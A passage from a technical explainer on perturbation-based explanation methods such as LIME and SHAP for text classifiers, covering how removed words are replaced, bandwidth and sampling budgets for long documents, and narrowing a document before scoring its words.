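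When removing words changes a text's meaning, averaging over the altered copies distorts the scores, as it did for "good" in the review "not good". Suppose a classifier predicts whether a shop will refund a damaged product. The word "damaged" points towards a refund when "not" is present and towards a refusal when "not" is removed. Averaging these opposite effects may give "damaged" a score near zero, even though the decision depends on it. Making the copies more fluent does not solve this. Scoring the whole clause as one unit, or giving "not" and "damaged" an interaction score, helps more. A mask token may help a little because it marks that a word is missing between "are" and "available".

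### A broken note with a confident prediction

Miok and colleagues showed that a classifier can assign high probabilities to broken text. In their third demonstration, they wrote a short note about an invented patient, a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain. They used LIME to make 500 altered copies of the note and ran each one through their classifier for long hospital stays. One copy began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain", and the classifier gave it a 0.778 probability of a long stay. Of the 500 copies, 86 (17.2%) scored above 0.75, including some with only ten tokens.

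They call this a fundamental flaw in methods that alter the text. It shows that a high probability is no evidence that the text makes sense, but it does not show that LIME's explanation was wrong. LIME works from the differences between outputs, and they do not report the score of the intact note. If the intact note scored 0.95, the broken copy scored about 0.17 lower, which is the kind of fall LIME is supposed to measure. If the intact note scored 0.60, deleting much of it made the classifier more confident, which would be harder to explain.

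The broken copy also kept "65-year-old", "diabetes", "chronic", "pain" and "nitroglycerin". A doctor shown only those words might also guess a long stay. Even before LIME deleted anything, the note was unusual for this classifier. It was much shorter than the summaries the classifier had trained on, and those summaries described patients with kidney stones, which the invented patient does not have.

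### What a score on broken text measures

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that scores from broken copies reflect influences that readers do not expect. Readers expect a feature attribution to reflect how the model learned from its data to treat a word as evidence. But the training data contained no broken copies, so it had little effect on the model's outputs for them. Those outputs depend heavily on other things, such as the model's random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the *model prior*, meaning the tendencies the model had before training because of its designer's choices.

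Their example is a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that many text classifiers build on, trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the method replaces it with a mask token, so the altered copy of every word is the same single token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Suppose the model gives "pleasant" a 0.8 probability of being positive. If its output for the mask happens to be 0.5, "pleasant" scores +0.3. If another training run gives the mask 0.9, "pleasant" scores −0.1, even if the two runs agree on every real word.

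Hase and colleagues object to what explanations based on broken text communicate. They call these explanations *socially misaligned* because they give people a different kind of information from the kind they expect. They accept that the model's behaviour on broken text is still its behaviour. An older objection held that one can't tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues answer that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, since replacing the words is what changed the output, and a model that had learned to handle broken text would be a different model.

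The reply is good enough for some purposes. For example, scores from broken copies are directly relevant to an engineer who wants to know what a deployed spam filter does with clipped or garbled messages. But a patient who asks why a classifier predicted a long hospital stay wants to know which parts of the note counted as evidence, so it matters to the patient if a score would have been different after another random start. The argument shows that scores can change in this way, but how much this matters depends on the model and the replacement rule.

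### Five replacement rules compared

Hase and colleagues therefore compared five rules on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random starting points, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured how far accuracy fell. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any difference would come from the rule.

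| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | The full sequence, but no other token can draw on the removed ones | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A placeholder in each gap | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text with the gaps closed | Up to 4.72 points below blocked attention (RoBERTa, reviews) |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent the token | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, reviews) |
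| Filled-in words | Likely words from a language model, with the outputs averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

On SNLI, the better of the top two rules beat the third-best by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or the mask token for models with ordinary training. When they ran LIME, they used blocked attention instead of deletion.

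The poor result for filled-in words is surprising, because those copies should look the most like real text. But accuracy is a doubtful measure for this rule, because filling in adds new evidence, while the other four rules only remove it. Suppose the review "The film was not good" loses "not" and "good", and a language model fills the gaps to give "The film was really great". A classifier that calls this positive is right about the text it received, but the test counts an error because the original label was negative. Accuracy can therefore fall because the meaning changed, even when the grammar is fine, and the test does not separate this from a fall caused by bad grammar. Accuracy is a fairer measure for the rules that add no words, though a model can still label a strange text correctly for a bad reason.

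According to SHAP's documentation, a setting lets one mask token replace a whole run of consecutive removed tokens. If "unless the product arrives" is removed from the refund sentence, the model may receive four mask tokens or one, depending on this setting. With only one, the input doesn't show whether a word or a whole clause is missing.

### Filling the gaps with likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue for filling in removed words with other words in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Their example is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier called positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma appeared to matter. Replacing the comma with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. They conclude that the comma was unimportant and that the probability fell to 0.890 because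 the padding token had made the sentence strange.

Their method asks BERT which tokens could plausibly stand in the gap, runs the classifier on each version, and averages the outputs according to how likely each token is:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\;p(y\mid x_{-i},w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, $w$ is a candidate replacement and $y$ is the label. The token's score is the difference between the original output and this average, measured in log-odds. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the average includes only candidates with a likelihood above 0.00001.

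On film reviews, the method gave an average score of 0.053 to words that people had tagged as neutral, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the words. It also did best on a version of the deletion test that replaced the top-scored words instead of removing them.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced these results in *Double Trouble* but disputed the conclusion. The last test was biased towards filling in because it also used BERT to replace the words. When they deleted the words instead, filling in came last. They then compared filling in with deleting one word at a time, using added tests without this bias. In one test, they removed the top-scored words from all the reviews, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. Only one of six comparisons gave a statistically significant difference, and it favoured deletion.

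They trace the problem to words that are easy to guess. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for takeoff, BERT is 99.97% sure that the missing word before "air balloons" is "hot". Nearly all of the average therefore comes from the original sentence, and "hot" scores close to zero. If we use plain probabilities in place of log-odds, the formula shows this directly. When BERT gives the original word a likelihood of $q$, the score becomes

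$$(1-q)\times(\text{original output}-\text{average output with other words})$$

With $q=0.9$, a word that moves the output from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.08 instead of 0.8. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time. Those scores came from BERT's ability to guess the removed words and hardly depended on the classifier.

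This is a serious weakness for long documents, which repeat their own vocabulary. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% of the time on the film reviews, which average about 20 tokens, and 65% of the time on reading-comprehension texts that average 299. In a contract that calls someone "the tenant" on every page, almost every occurrence of "tenant" is easy to guess. A near-zero score then means that the word added little to what the rest of the text implied, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

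Deleting a single word also does little damage. In their tests it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points, so filling in the missing word could not improve accuracy much. Accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points on LIME's copies, which lose many words at once. Some of that loss must come from the information removed with the words, but filling them in clearly has more room to help.

Pham and colleagues therefore used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies as well. They put only the most likely word in each gap, because 150 gaps with ten candidates each have $10^{150}$ combinations, too many to average over. The new version of LIME did slightly but consistently better on the retraining tests, but agreed slightly less well with the words people had marked as important. The gain may be small because BERT sometimes restores the word LIME had removed. LIME still records that word as absent from the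 copy, which weakens the word's score.

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, a method that replaces a removed word with a random word of the same part of speech. If the removed word is positive or negative, the replacement has the opposite sentiment. Replacing "great" with "awful" can show whether a sentiment classifier relies on "great", while replacing it with "amazing" would not, because both words are positive. For example, the restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" might become "great drinks decent view slow service".

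The copies have nouns and adjectives in the right places but still often make little sense. FRED also changes the meaning on purpose, so its scores measure the effect of replacing a word with its opposite, which will usually be larger than the effect of leaving the word out. This suits sentiment, but the opposite of "tenant" or "nitroglycerin" is less clear, and FRED replaces such neutral words with random words of the same type.

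Newer language models can write much better replacements than BERT. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses one to rewrite the masked parts of a text fluently, with some replacements meant to be neutral and others meant to bring the text close to a different decision. It reports ROC-AUC scores 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's on sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this measure and a random one scores 0.5, so a 135% improvement is possible only if standard LIME scored 0.43 or lower, which is worse than chance. The largest gain therefore reflects how badly standard LIME failed on that task more than how good the new method is.

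### Training the model on altered copies

Hase and colleagues prefer to change how the model is trained. For every training example, they add a copy with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, keeping the original label. BERT models trained this way on SNLI were up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered copies than models with ordinary training. The choice of replacement rule also mattered much less. The only significant difference they found was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were removed. They left filling in the removed words out of the comparison because it was too slow. On intact text, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

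Because the model has learned from many incomplete texts with their original labels, its output on an altered copy estimates how likely the label is given the remaining words. This estimate is a sensible basis for a score, and random starting weights should affect it less. Hase and colleagues do not claim that the training completely removes the influence of those weights.

Keeping the original label can cause trouble when a deletion reverses the meaning. If the negative review "not good" loses "not", the training copy is still labelled negative. With plain deletion, the copy is simply "good", which could also be a short positive review, so the model receives contradictory labels for the same text. With a mask token in the gap, the model can learn that the missing word may have been a negation. Hase and colleagues find deletion acceptable after this training, but marking the gap seems safer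 for documents full of negations and conditions.

The larger obstacle is that retraining requires access to the model and produces a different one. Someone who has to justify a decision a bank's classifier made last month cannot retrain the classifier and explain the new version instead. Retraining suits people who are still building a model and know they will have to explain it.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to correct the model's outputs without changing the model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study *missingness bias*, a systematic shift towards certain labels when parts of the input are missing. In one of their examples, a brain scan classifier shifts towards "healthy" as they black out parts of the image, even while the tumour remains visible. A similar shift in text would distort LIME's scores. If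 each missing word lowered the output by the same amount, LIME would add that amount to every word's score just because the word was present.

Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's raw scores for the $m$ possible labels by a matrix and adds a constant to each:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

It chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an altered copy matches the model's own prediction on the intact text as often as possible. For a question with four possible answers, this means fitting 20 numbers, which takes seconds. The bias grows with the share of missing words, so it fits a separate correction for each share. On images, tables of patient data and medical exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, these separate corrections often reduced the bias more than retraining did. A single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

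A correction as simple as MCal can remove a general drift towards one label, but it can't recover how the model would have interpreted a particular missing word. The evidence that it improves explanations comes mainly from brain scans. For text, Sridhar and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a cancer patient. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical side effect of the drug in question, and less to "suprapubic", which only gives the location of the pain. They note that medical experts still need to check such examples. MCal also needs the model's raw scores, which some vendors do not provide.

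### Language models that never learned to fill gaps

BERT spent its training guessing masked words, which may be why the mask token worked so well for it. Most large language models learn to predict the next word instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested such a model, Gemma-2b, in two versions: one fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and a general version trained to follow instructions. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in each review and checked whether the model found the result less probable than 99% of the original reviews. If it did, they counted the copy as out-of-distribution. The percentages below are ranges over three ways of choosing which tokens to replace:

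| Replacement rule | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-following Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Words filled in by a trained editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the general model, the mask token is among the worst rules and filled-in words are the best, the reverse of what Hase and colleagues found with BERT. The measure differs as well as the model. It asks how unusual the text is and ignores whether the label survives, so it does not penalise filling in for changing the meaning. (The editor in this experiment was in fact trying to change the label.)

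The low figures for the fine-tuned model have two possible explanations. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged text. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise unusual text. If so, the copies may be just as unusual as before, but the model has become worse at detecting it.

Researchers still treat the mask token as neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts to large language models with a mask token and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. The Gemma results give good reason to doubt that this is true in general.

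Masks can disrupt even a model trained on them. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masks and so encounter them constantly. Adding extra masks to the input of one such model, LLaDA, lowered its performance by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-following version. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. In a second model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects.

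Deletion has its own problems, especially when it removes function words such as "not", "unless" and "the", which hold a sentence together. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) finds that deleting function words hurts language models' grammatical judgements more than masking them, because a mask preserves the word's position. No single replacement rule suits every model, so a practical check is to run the same explanation under two rules, with the same model and document. If the top words change more between the two rules than between repeated runs of one rule, the choice of rule is responsible.

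The evidence is mixed on whether better language models cope with missing words well enough to solve the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models, while paraphrases by a language model did little harm. All of these changes are milder than LIME's deletions. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) had language models identify the author or genre of passages from novels, and found that masking stop words and shuffling the word order did the most damage. For authorship, the damage depended mostly on how many words were masked rather than on which type.

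Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found much more tolerance of missing words. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 programming problems and deleted a tenth of the remaining words at each of ten steps. When the name of the required function was left in place, the models still solved about 85% of the shortened problems, close to their rate on the intact ones. Ten such deletions remove about 65% of the prompt, though the paper describes the final step as losing 90%.

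When Ismailov and Asanova changed a problem's meaning by swapping a single decisive word, such as "max" for "min", 46% of the same models' programs still solved the original problem. The problems come from a public website, so the models were probably trained on many of them and could recognise them from a few words. Hiding the function name lowered the success rate on the shortened problems to about 65%, which supports this explanation.

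This tolerance makes a model's decisions harder to explain. If a model recognises a standard contract or a well-known court ruling from any few of its phrases, deleting words changes its output very little, and LIME and SHAP give nearly every word a score close to zero. The copies no longer confuse the model, but the scores give almost no information about which words it used.

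## Sampling enough altered copies of a long document

Whichever replacement rule the user picks, the scores also depend on how many altered copies the model gets to see. LIME's default of 5,000 is the same for a one-line review and a 40-page contract, and the average copy lacks about half the distinct words in both. But the longer the document, the fewer copies stay close to it:

| Distinct words | Words missing from the average copy | Copies missing exactly one word | Copies missing one particular word and no other |
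|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 556 | 62 |
| 100 | about 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 5 | 0.005 |

The first row is the refund sentence. At 1,000 distinct words, it would take about 200 runs of LIME to expect a single copy in which one particular word is the only one missing. Only about 250 of the 5,000 copies in a run lack 50 words or fewer. Those copies lack about 25 words on average, so any given word is missing from about six of them. LIME has more evidence about the word, which is missing from about 2,500 copies in all, but nearly all of those also lack hundreds of other words.

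### How much a distant copy counts

LIME gives distant copies less weight, which ought to help. For a copy that lacks $s$ of the $d$ distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau write the weight as

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The *bandwidth*, $\nu$, sets how quickly the weight falls as more words go missing. The default is 0.25, which appears as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100. For a copy missing half the words, the square root is 0.71, so the bracket is 0.29 and its square is 0.086. Dividing by $2\times0.25^2=0.125$ gives 0.69, so the weight is $e^{-0.69}=0.50$. The weight is 0.98 for a copy missing 10% of the words and 0.02 for one missing 90%.

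LIME's formula weights each altered copy only by the share of words removed, so a copy missing 500 of 1,000 words gets the same weight as one missing 5 of 10. After weighting, the average copy still lacks about 30% of the distinct words, or 300 out of 1,000. The 250 copies closest to the original carry only about a tenth of the total weight.

So LIME's explanation of a long document is local in a fairly weak sense. Every copy is made from this document's words, and nearer copies count more, but the surrogate mostly describes how the model behaves on texts with hundreds of words missing. Suppose a model outputs 1 if ten particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, so that deleting any one of them from the document changes the output from 1 to 0. For a document with many distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each of the ten a LIME score of only about 0.08 at the default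 bandwidth, because most copies are missing at least one of the others. That score would badly mislead a reader who wants to know what deleting one word would do.

A smaller bandwidth makes the explanation more local but also noisier. The table below shows this for a document with many distinct words. The last column assumes the surrogate fits the model's outputs equally well at each bandwidth.

| Bandwidth (value in the software) | Weight with 10% missing | Weight with 50% missing | Average share missing after weighting | Copies needed for equal precision |
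|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (25) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 30% | 5,000 |
| 0.10 (10) | 0.88 | 0.01 | 14% | about 14,000 |
| 0.05 (5) | 0.59 | almost 0 | 8% | about 41,000 |

A smaller bandwidth requires more copies because it changes only the weights. LIME still draws copies at every distance from the original, then gives most of them almost no weight. The original LIME paper describes the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weighting. *02 understanding lime*, a set of research notes on the method, argues that this robustness depends on the choice of weights, and the table supports this. To get a local explanation, it would be better to change the sampling, for instance by removing at most 5% of the words from each copy, than to shrink the bandwidth and effectively discard most of the model calls.

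The choice of bandwidth can also reverse a conclusion. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so LIME's explanation at the default bandwidth shows "came" as supporting the label. Each sign describes the model's average behaviour over a different range of texts, so neither is an error. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. For a small decision tree, however, they found that the words kept the same order at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35, although the scores varied more between runs at 0.05.

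### The ninth-power theorem

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved how many copies are enough for LIME's coefficients to settle. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, the coefficients taken together will be within a distance $\epsilon$ of their settled values, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if the number of copies is at least

$$n\;\geq\;C\,d^{9}\,e^{10/\nu^2}\,\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

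where $C$ is about $1.2\times10^{10}$. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies $d^9$ by 512, and the logarithm adds slightly more.

The theorem gives a number of copies that is certainly enough, but far fewer may do, so a document twice as long doesn't necessarily need 512 times as many. For a review with 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth, a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about $6\times10^{95}$ copies. Yet in the paper's experiments on reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words, LIME's coefficients came close to the predicted values with 5,000 copies.

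The ninth power comes from a step in the proof that limits how much the regression can magnify sampling errors. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that this limit is higher than necessary. The improvement they consider plausible would reduce the ninth power to a seventh if the rest of the proof stayed the same. They also tried a review with 52 distinct words and saw no visible loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the bound is loose, but a contract's vocabulary is much larger.

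### Scores shrink faster than the noise

A rougher calculation is more useful for setting a budget. Let $\sigma$ be the typical amount by which the surrogate misses the model's output on a copy. If we treat these misses as random noise, the matrices in Mardaoui and Garreau's proof give an approximate *standard error* for each coefficient, meaning the typical distance between the score from one run and the score that unlimited copies would give. At the default bandwidth it is

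$$\text{standard error}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8}{n-d}}$$

The approximation is reasonable with at least five copies per distinct word. With 5,000 copies and a typical miss of 0.1, the standard error of the scores rises only from about 0.0040 for a short document with 50 distinct words to about 0.0045 for a long one with 1,000.

The scores, however, tend to shrink as the document gets longer, because a probability can change by at most 1 between the empty text and the full one. If 50 words share that change equally, each scores 0.02, about five times the standard error. If 1,000 words share it, each scores 0.001, less than a quarter of the standard error, and LIME can't identify which words mattered. To restore the original ratio, the standard error would have to be 20 times smaller, which takes about 400 times as many copies, or two million. Under these assumptions, the number of copies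 has to grow with the square of the number of words, which is much slower than the ninth power but still impractical.

Real evidence is rarely spread so evenly. A word that scores 0.3 will stand out from noise of 0.0045 in a document of any length, and a classifier that relies on a few such words can be explained reasonably well with 5,000 copies. The lower-ranked words are less reliable. Among 1,000 words that the model ignores, about ten will score above 0.0115 or below −0.0115 by chance. If the model relies on three strong words and many weak ones, the other seven places in LIME's default list of ten may go to words that rank highly only because of which copies they happened to be missing from, and the display doesn't distinguish them from the first three.

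### More words than copies

When there are more units than copies, the copies alone cannot determine the surrogate's coefficients. A surrogate for 1,000 distinct words has 1,001 unknown coefficients, including the intercept, and each copy supplies one equation. With fewer than 1,001 copies, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the model's outputs perfectly, and the ridge penalty determines which set the user sees.

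Suppose "refund" and "damaged" are both present or both absent in every copy, and the output is 0.4 higher when they are present. Any two scores that add up to 0.4 fit the data equally well, such as 0.4 and 0, 0 and 0.4, or 1.4 and −1. Of these pairs, 0.2 and 0.2 has the smallest penalty, because the penalty is the sum of the squared scores. The copies contain no information about how to divide the 0.4 between the two words, so the equal scores are not evidence that the words matter equally.

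The same thing happens less visibly with a full set of words. If ridge regression estimates scores for 1,000 words from 100 copies, and the words' effects simply add up, it gives each word on average about a tenth of its true score and scatters the rest over the other words. A single word with a true score of 0.3 would get about 0.03 and would probably still rank first. If 100 words contribute equally, the scattered credit is about as large as their own scores, and the ranking is close to useless. Checking the surrogate's fit doesn't reveal the problem, because a surrogate with so many coefficients can match all 100 outputs almost exactly.

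Few documents have more than 5,000 distinct words, so LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies usually avoids this problem, but other software makes far fewer. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, makes 50 by default in its version of LIME. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, makes 100 and scores words. It also sets the probability of altering each word at 0.5, so nearly every copy of a 1,000-word text lacks between 450 and 550 words. All the copies are then about equally far from the original, and weighting them by distance has almost no effect. People also lower the number of copies themselves when each call to a large language model takes seconds or costs money. When Mardaoui and Garreau cut the number to 50 for a review with 29 distinct words, the scores varied wildly, even though there were still more copies than distinct words.

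A setting in LIME's software can cause the same problem. According to LIME's documentation, users can score each position of a word separately if the classifier uses word order, as nearly all modern language models do. A 6,000-word contract with 1,000 distinct words then has 6,000 units, more than the default number of copies. The documentation for ELI5, another library that explains text classifiers this way, warns that scoring positions separately can be noisier and need more copies.

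### What SHAP's default budgets buy

SHAP's estimators have the same problem. For 2,000 tokens, one cycle of the Permutation estimator takes 4,002 calls. SHAP's older interface runs ten cycles by default, which takes 40,020 calls. That is over an hour for one document at a tenth of a second per call, and about 22 hours at two seconds. A copy of the newer interface published by Tessl gives a default limit of 500 calls, which is too few for even one cycle on a text longer than 249 tokens, so users have to raise the limit to get Permutation scores for longer texts.

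The scores add up to the right total after a single cycle, which can make them look more accurate than they are. One cycle measures each token only twice. Ten cycles measure each token 20 times and reduce the random error by a factor of about three.

The Kernel estimator fits a regression, so it needs several copies per token, but the default number of copies in SHAP's documentation grows much too slowly with text length. A text of 20 tokens gets about 104 copies per token, one of 300 gets about nine, and one of 2,000 gets three. SHAP's weights do favour copies close to the original. If the estimator draws copies in proportion to those weights, about a third of the copies of a 2,000-token text lack 5% of the tokens or fewer, compared with a twentieth for LIME. However, another third keep 5% or fewer, and the model's outputs on these reflect how it treats fragments more than how it treats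 the document.

The table compares the default budgets. The figure in the last row comes from an older copy of *_partition.py*, the source code of SHAP's Partition estimator.

| Method | Calls for 300 units | Calls for 2,000 units | Calls per unit at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| LIME in Captum | 50 | 50 | 0.025 |
| LIME in Interpreto | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| SHAP, Kernel | 2,648 | 6,048 | 3 |
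| SHAP, Permutation (ten cycles) | 6,020 | 40,020 | 20 |
| SHAP, Partition | 500 | 500 | 0.25 |

These numbers change between releases, and SHAP's *Release notes* list version 0.52.0, from May 2026. It is safest to look up the installed version's defaults and record them with the explanation.

### When the Partition estimator runs out of calls

SHAP usually explains text with the Partition estimator, which by default calls the model at most 500 times. SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook gives a formula for exact Owen values in which the number of calls grows with the square of the number of tokens. By that formula, 2,000 tokens would take about four million calls, 8,000 times the default.

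In the code, two of the 500 calls run the model on the full text and the empty text. Each split of a group takes two more, one for each half, so the remaining 498 calls allow 249 splits. The estimator has to split a group separately for each combination of surrounding text. Dividing the whole document takes one split, dividing both halves takes four, dividing the quarters takes 16, and dividing the eighths takes 64. Those 85 splits divide a balanced tree over 2,000 tokens into 16 pieces of 125 tokens each. The remaining 164 splits are too few to complete the next level, which takes 256.

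The estimator doesn't divide the text evenly. It splits the highest-scoring group next, so it can reach single words in one part of the text while leaving another part whole. Even if it used its entire budget on one word, it could not fully isolate that word, because isolating one token among 2,000 in every combination of surroundings takes 2,047 splits, or 4,094 calls.

When the estimator runs out of model calls, it divides the credit for each unsplit group equally among the group's tokens, including commas. A token's score can also combine measured credit with an equal share of a group's credit, if the estimator tested that token individually in some contexts but not in others.

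This way of choosing splits can miss important sentences. If a paragraph contains one strongly positive sentence and one strongly negative one, their effects may cancel, leaving the paragraph's total close to zero. The estimator then puts the paragraph at the back of the queue and may never split it. If it doesn't, all the paragraph's tokens score close to zero, although two of its sentences strongly affect the output. The code uses random numbers only to break ties, so running the explanation again will usually produce the same splits and miss the same sentences.

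SHAP's coloured text display can help readers notice where the estimator did not split the text, because it shows each unsplit region as a single unit, according to SHAP's documentation. In the film-review example in SHAP's sentiment tutorial, "entertaining" has its own score of 0.085, while "fights with the great Van" appears as one piece labelled "0.026 / 5", a total of 0.026 for five tokens. The next piece begins with "Damme", which splits the actor's name between two pieces. The display can also merge tokens when their separate effects are small compared with their interaction, according to its reference page. Exporting the scores to a spreadsheet removes these labels and leaves five tokens with 0.0052 each. A run of identical scores on neighbouring tokens is a sign that the budget ran out there.

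The code can reach every token with fewer calls if its `fixed_context` setting is 1, which tests each group only with all the surrounding text present. Each group then needs just one split, and the whole tree over 2,000 tokens takes 4,000 calls, about as many as one Permutation cycle. Each token gets its leave-one-out score plus an equal share of the interactions within every group that contains it. This works badly for redundant evidence. If the same decisive fact appears in both halves of a report, removing either half alone changes nothing, so the code attributes the fact's effect to the interaction between the halves and spreads it evenly over all 2,000 tokens.

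### Setting a budget from document length

For LIME, the standard error gives a workable rule. First count the units, $d$. Then decide on the smallest score worth reporting, $\delta$, and require it to be at least four standard errors, so that even among 1,000 irrelevant words there is only about a 6% chance that any will reach it. Rearranging the formula gives

$$n=d+128\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

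with a minimum of $5d$, below which the formula is unreliable. If the surrogate typically misses by 0.1, the rule gives these numbers of copies:

| Units | Smallest score 0.05 | Smallest score 0.02 | Smallest score 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 562 | 3,250 | 12,850 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 13,100 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 13,800 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,800 |

The typical miss, $\sigma$, depends on the model and the document, so it has to be estimated from a trial run. LIME returns an $R^2$ value with each explanation, which is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Multiplying the standard deviation of the outputs by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ gives an estimate of $\sigma$. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4 and $R^2$ is 0.75, the typical miss is 0.2, and the second term in the formula is four times as large as in the table. A low $R^2$ also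 means that a straight line describes the model poorly. More copies will make the coefficients settle on the best straight-line fit, but that fit will still be poor.

For SHAP's Permutation estimator, it is easier to use the results to determine when to stop. After several cycles, the variation between them can be used to calculate a standard error for each token. *permshap* automates this for more than eight features, sampling until the values are precise enough and reporting the standard errors. The *general usage* guide for shapr, another R package, describes a similar rule that stops sampling once every standard deviation is below 2% of the range of the Shapley values. If the scores run from −0.1 to +0.3, the threshold is 0.008. Such a rule adapts to the document but may require far more calls than the user can pay for, so it needs an upper limit. The user should report with the explanation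 whether sampling reached that limit before the values were precise enough.

The number of model calls is often fixed, so the user has to work out how many units it allows. With 1,000 calls, LIME can score about 200 units at five copies each, ten Permutation cycles can cover 49 units, and the Partition estimator can calculate exact Owen values for about 30. A 2,000-token contract far exceeds all three limits if each token is a unit. If the contract has 80 sentences, using sentences as units reduces ten Permutation cycles from 40,020 calls to 1,620 and lowers LIME's minimum to 400 copies.

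## Narrowing a long document before scoring its words

Scoring the 80 sentences of a contract is practical, but sentence scores don't show which words mattered. A coarse-to-fine method scores large pieces of the document, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into smaller pieces and scores those. It repeats this until so few words remain that testing several altered copies of the text for each word is practical.

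Suppose a 6,000-word contract has 60 paragraphs of 100 words, each with five sentences. At five copies per unit, scoring every word position takes 30,000 model calls. If we score the paragraphs first, that takes 300 calls. Scoring the 25 sentences in the five highest-scoring paragraphs takes another 125. Scoring the 100 words in the five highest-scoring sentences takes 500 more. The three steps take 925 calls in total, about 3% of 30,000.

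Narrowing only works if a paragraph's score shows whether it contains an important sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested this for leave-one-out scores in *AttriBoT*, using questions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered from Wikipedia paragraphs. The effect of removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time. A paragraph can still score close to zero if the effects of two of its sentences cancel out, which is also how SHAP's Partition estimator misses important sentences.

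They also tried a *proxy model*, a smaller model that takes less compute and stands in for the *target model*, the one whose decision needs explaining. Leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter version correlated at 0.88.

### How Focus-LIME divides the work

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a proxy model to narrow the document and the target model to score the words that remain:

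1. Split the document into paragraphs.
2. Run LIME on the proxy model with paragraphs as units, and keep the highest-scoring paragraphs.
3. Split those into sentences, run LIME on the proxy again and keep the best sentences. Stop when the remaining text is short enough.
4. Make altered copies of the whole document in which each surviving word has a 50% chance of being removed. The rest of the document stays as it was.
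5. Run the target model on these copies and fit LIME's surrogate to its outputs, with one coefficient for each surviving word.

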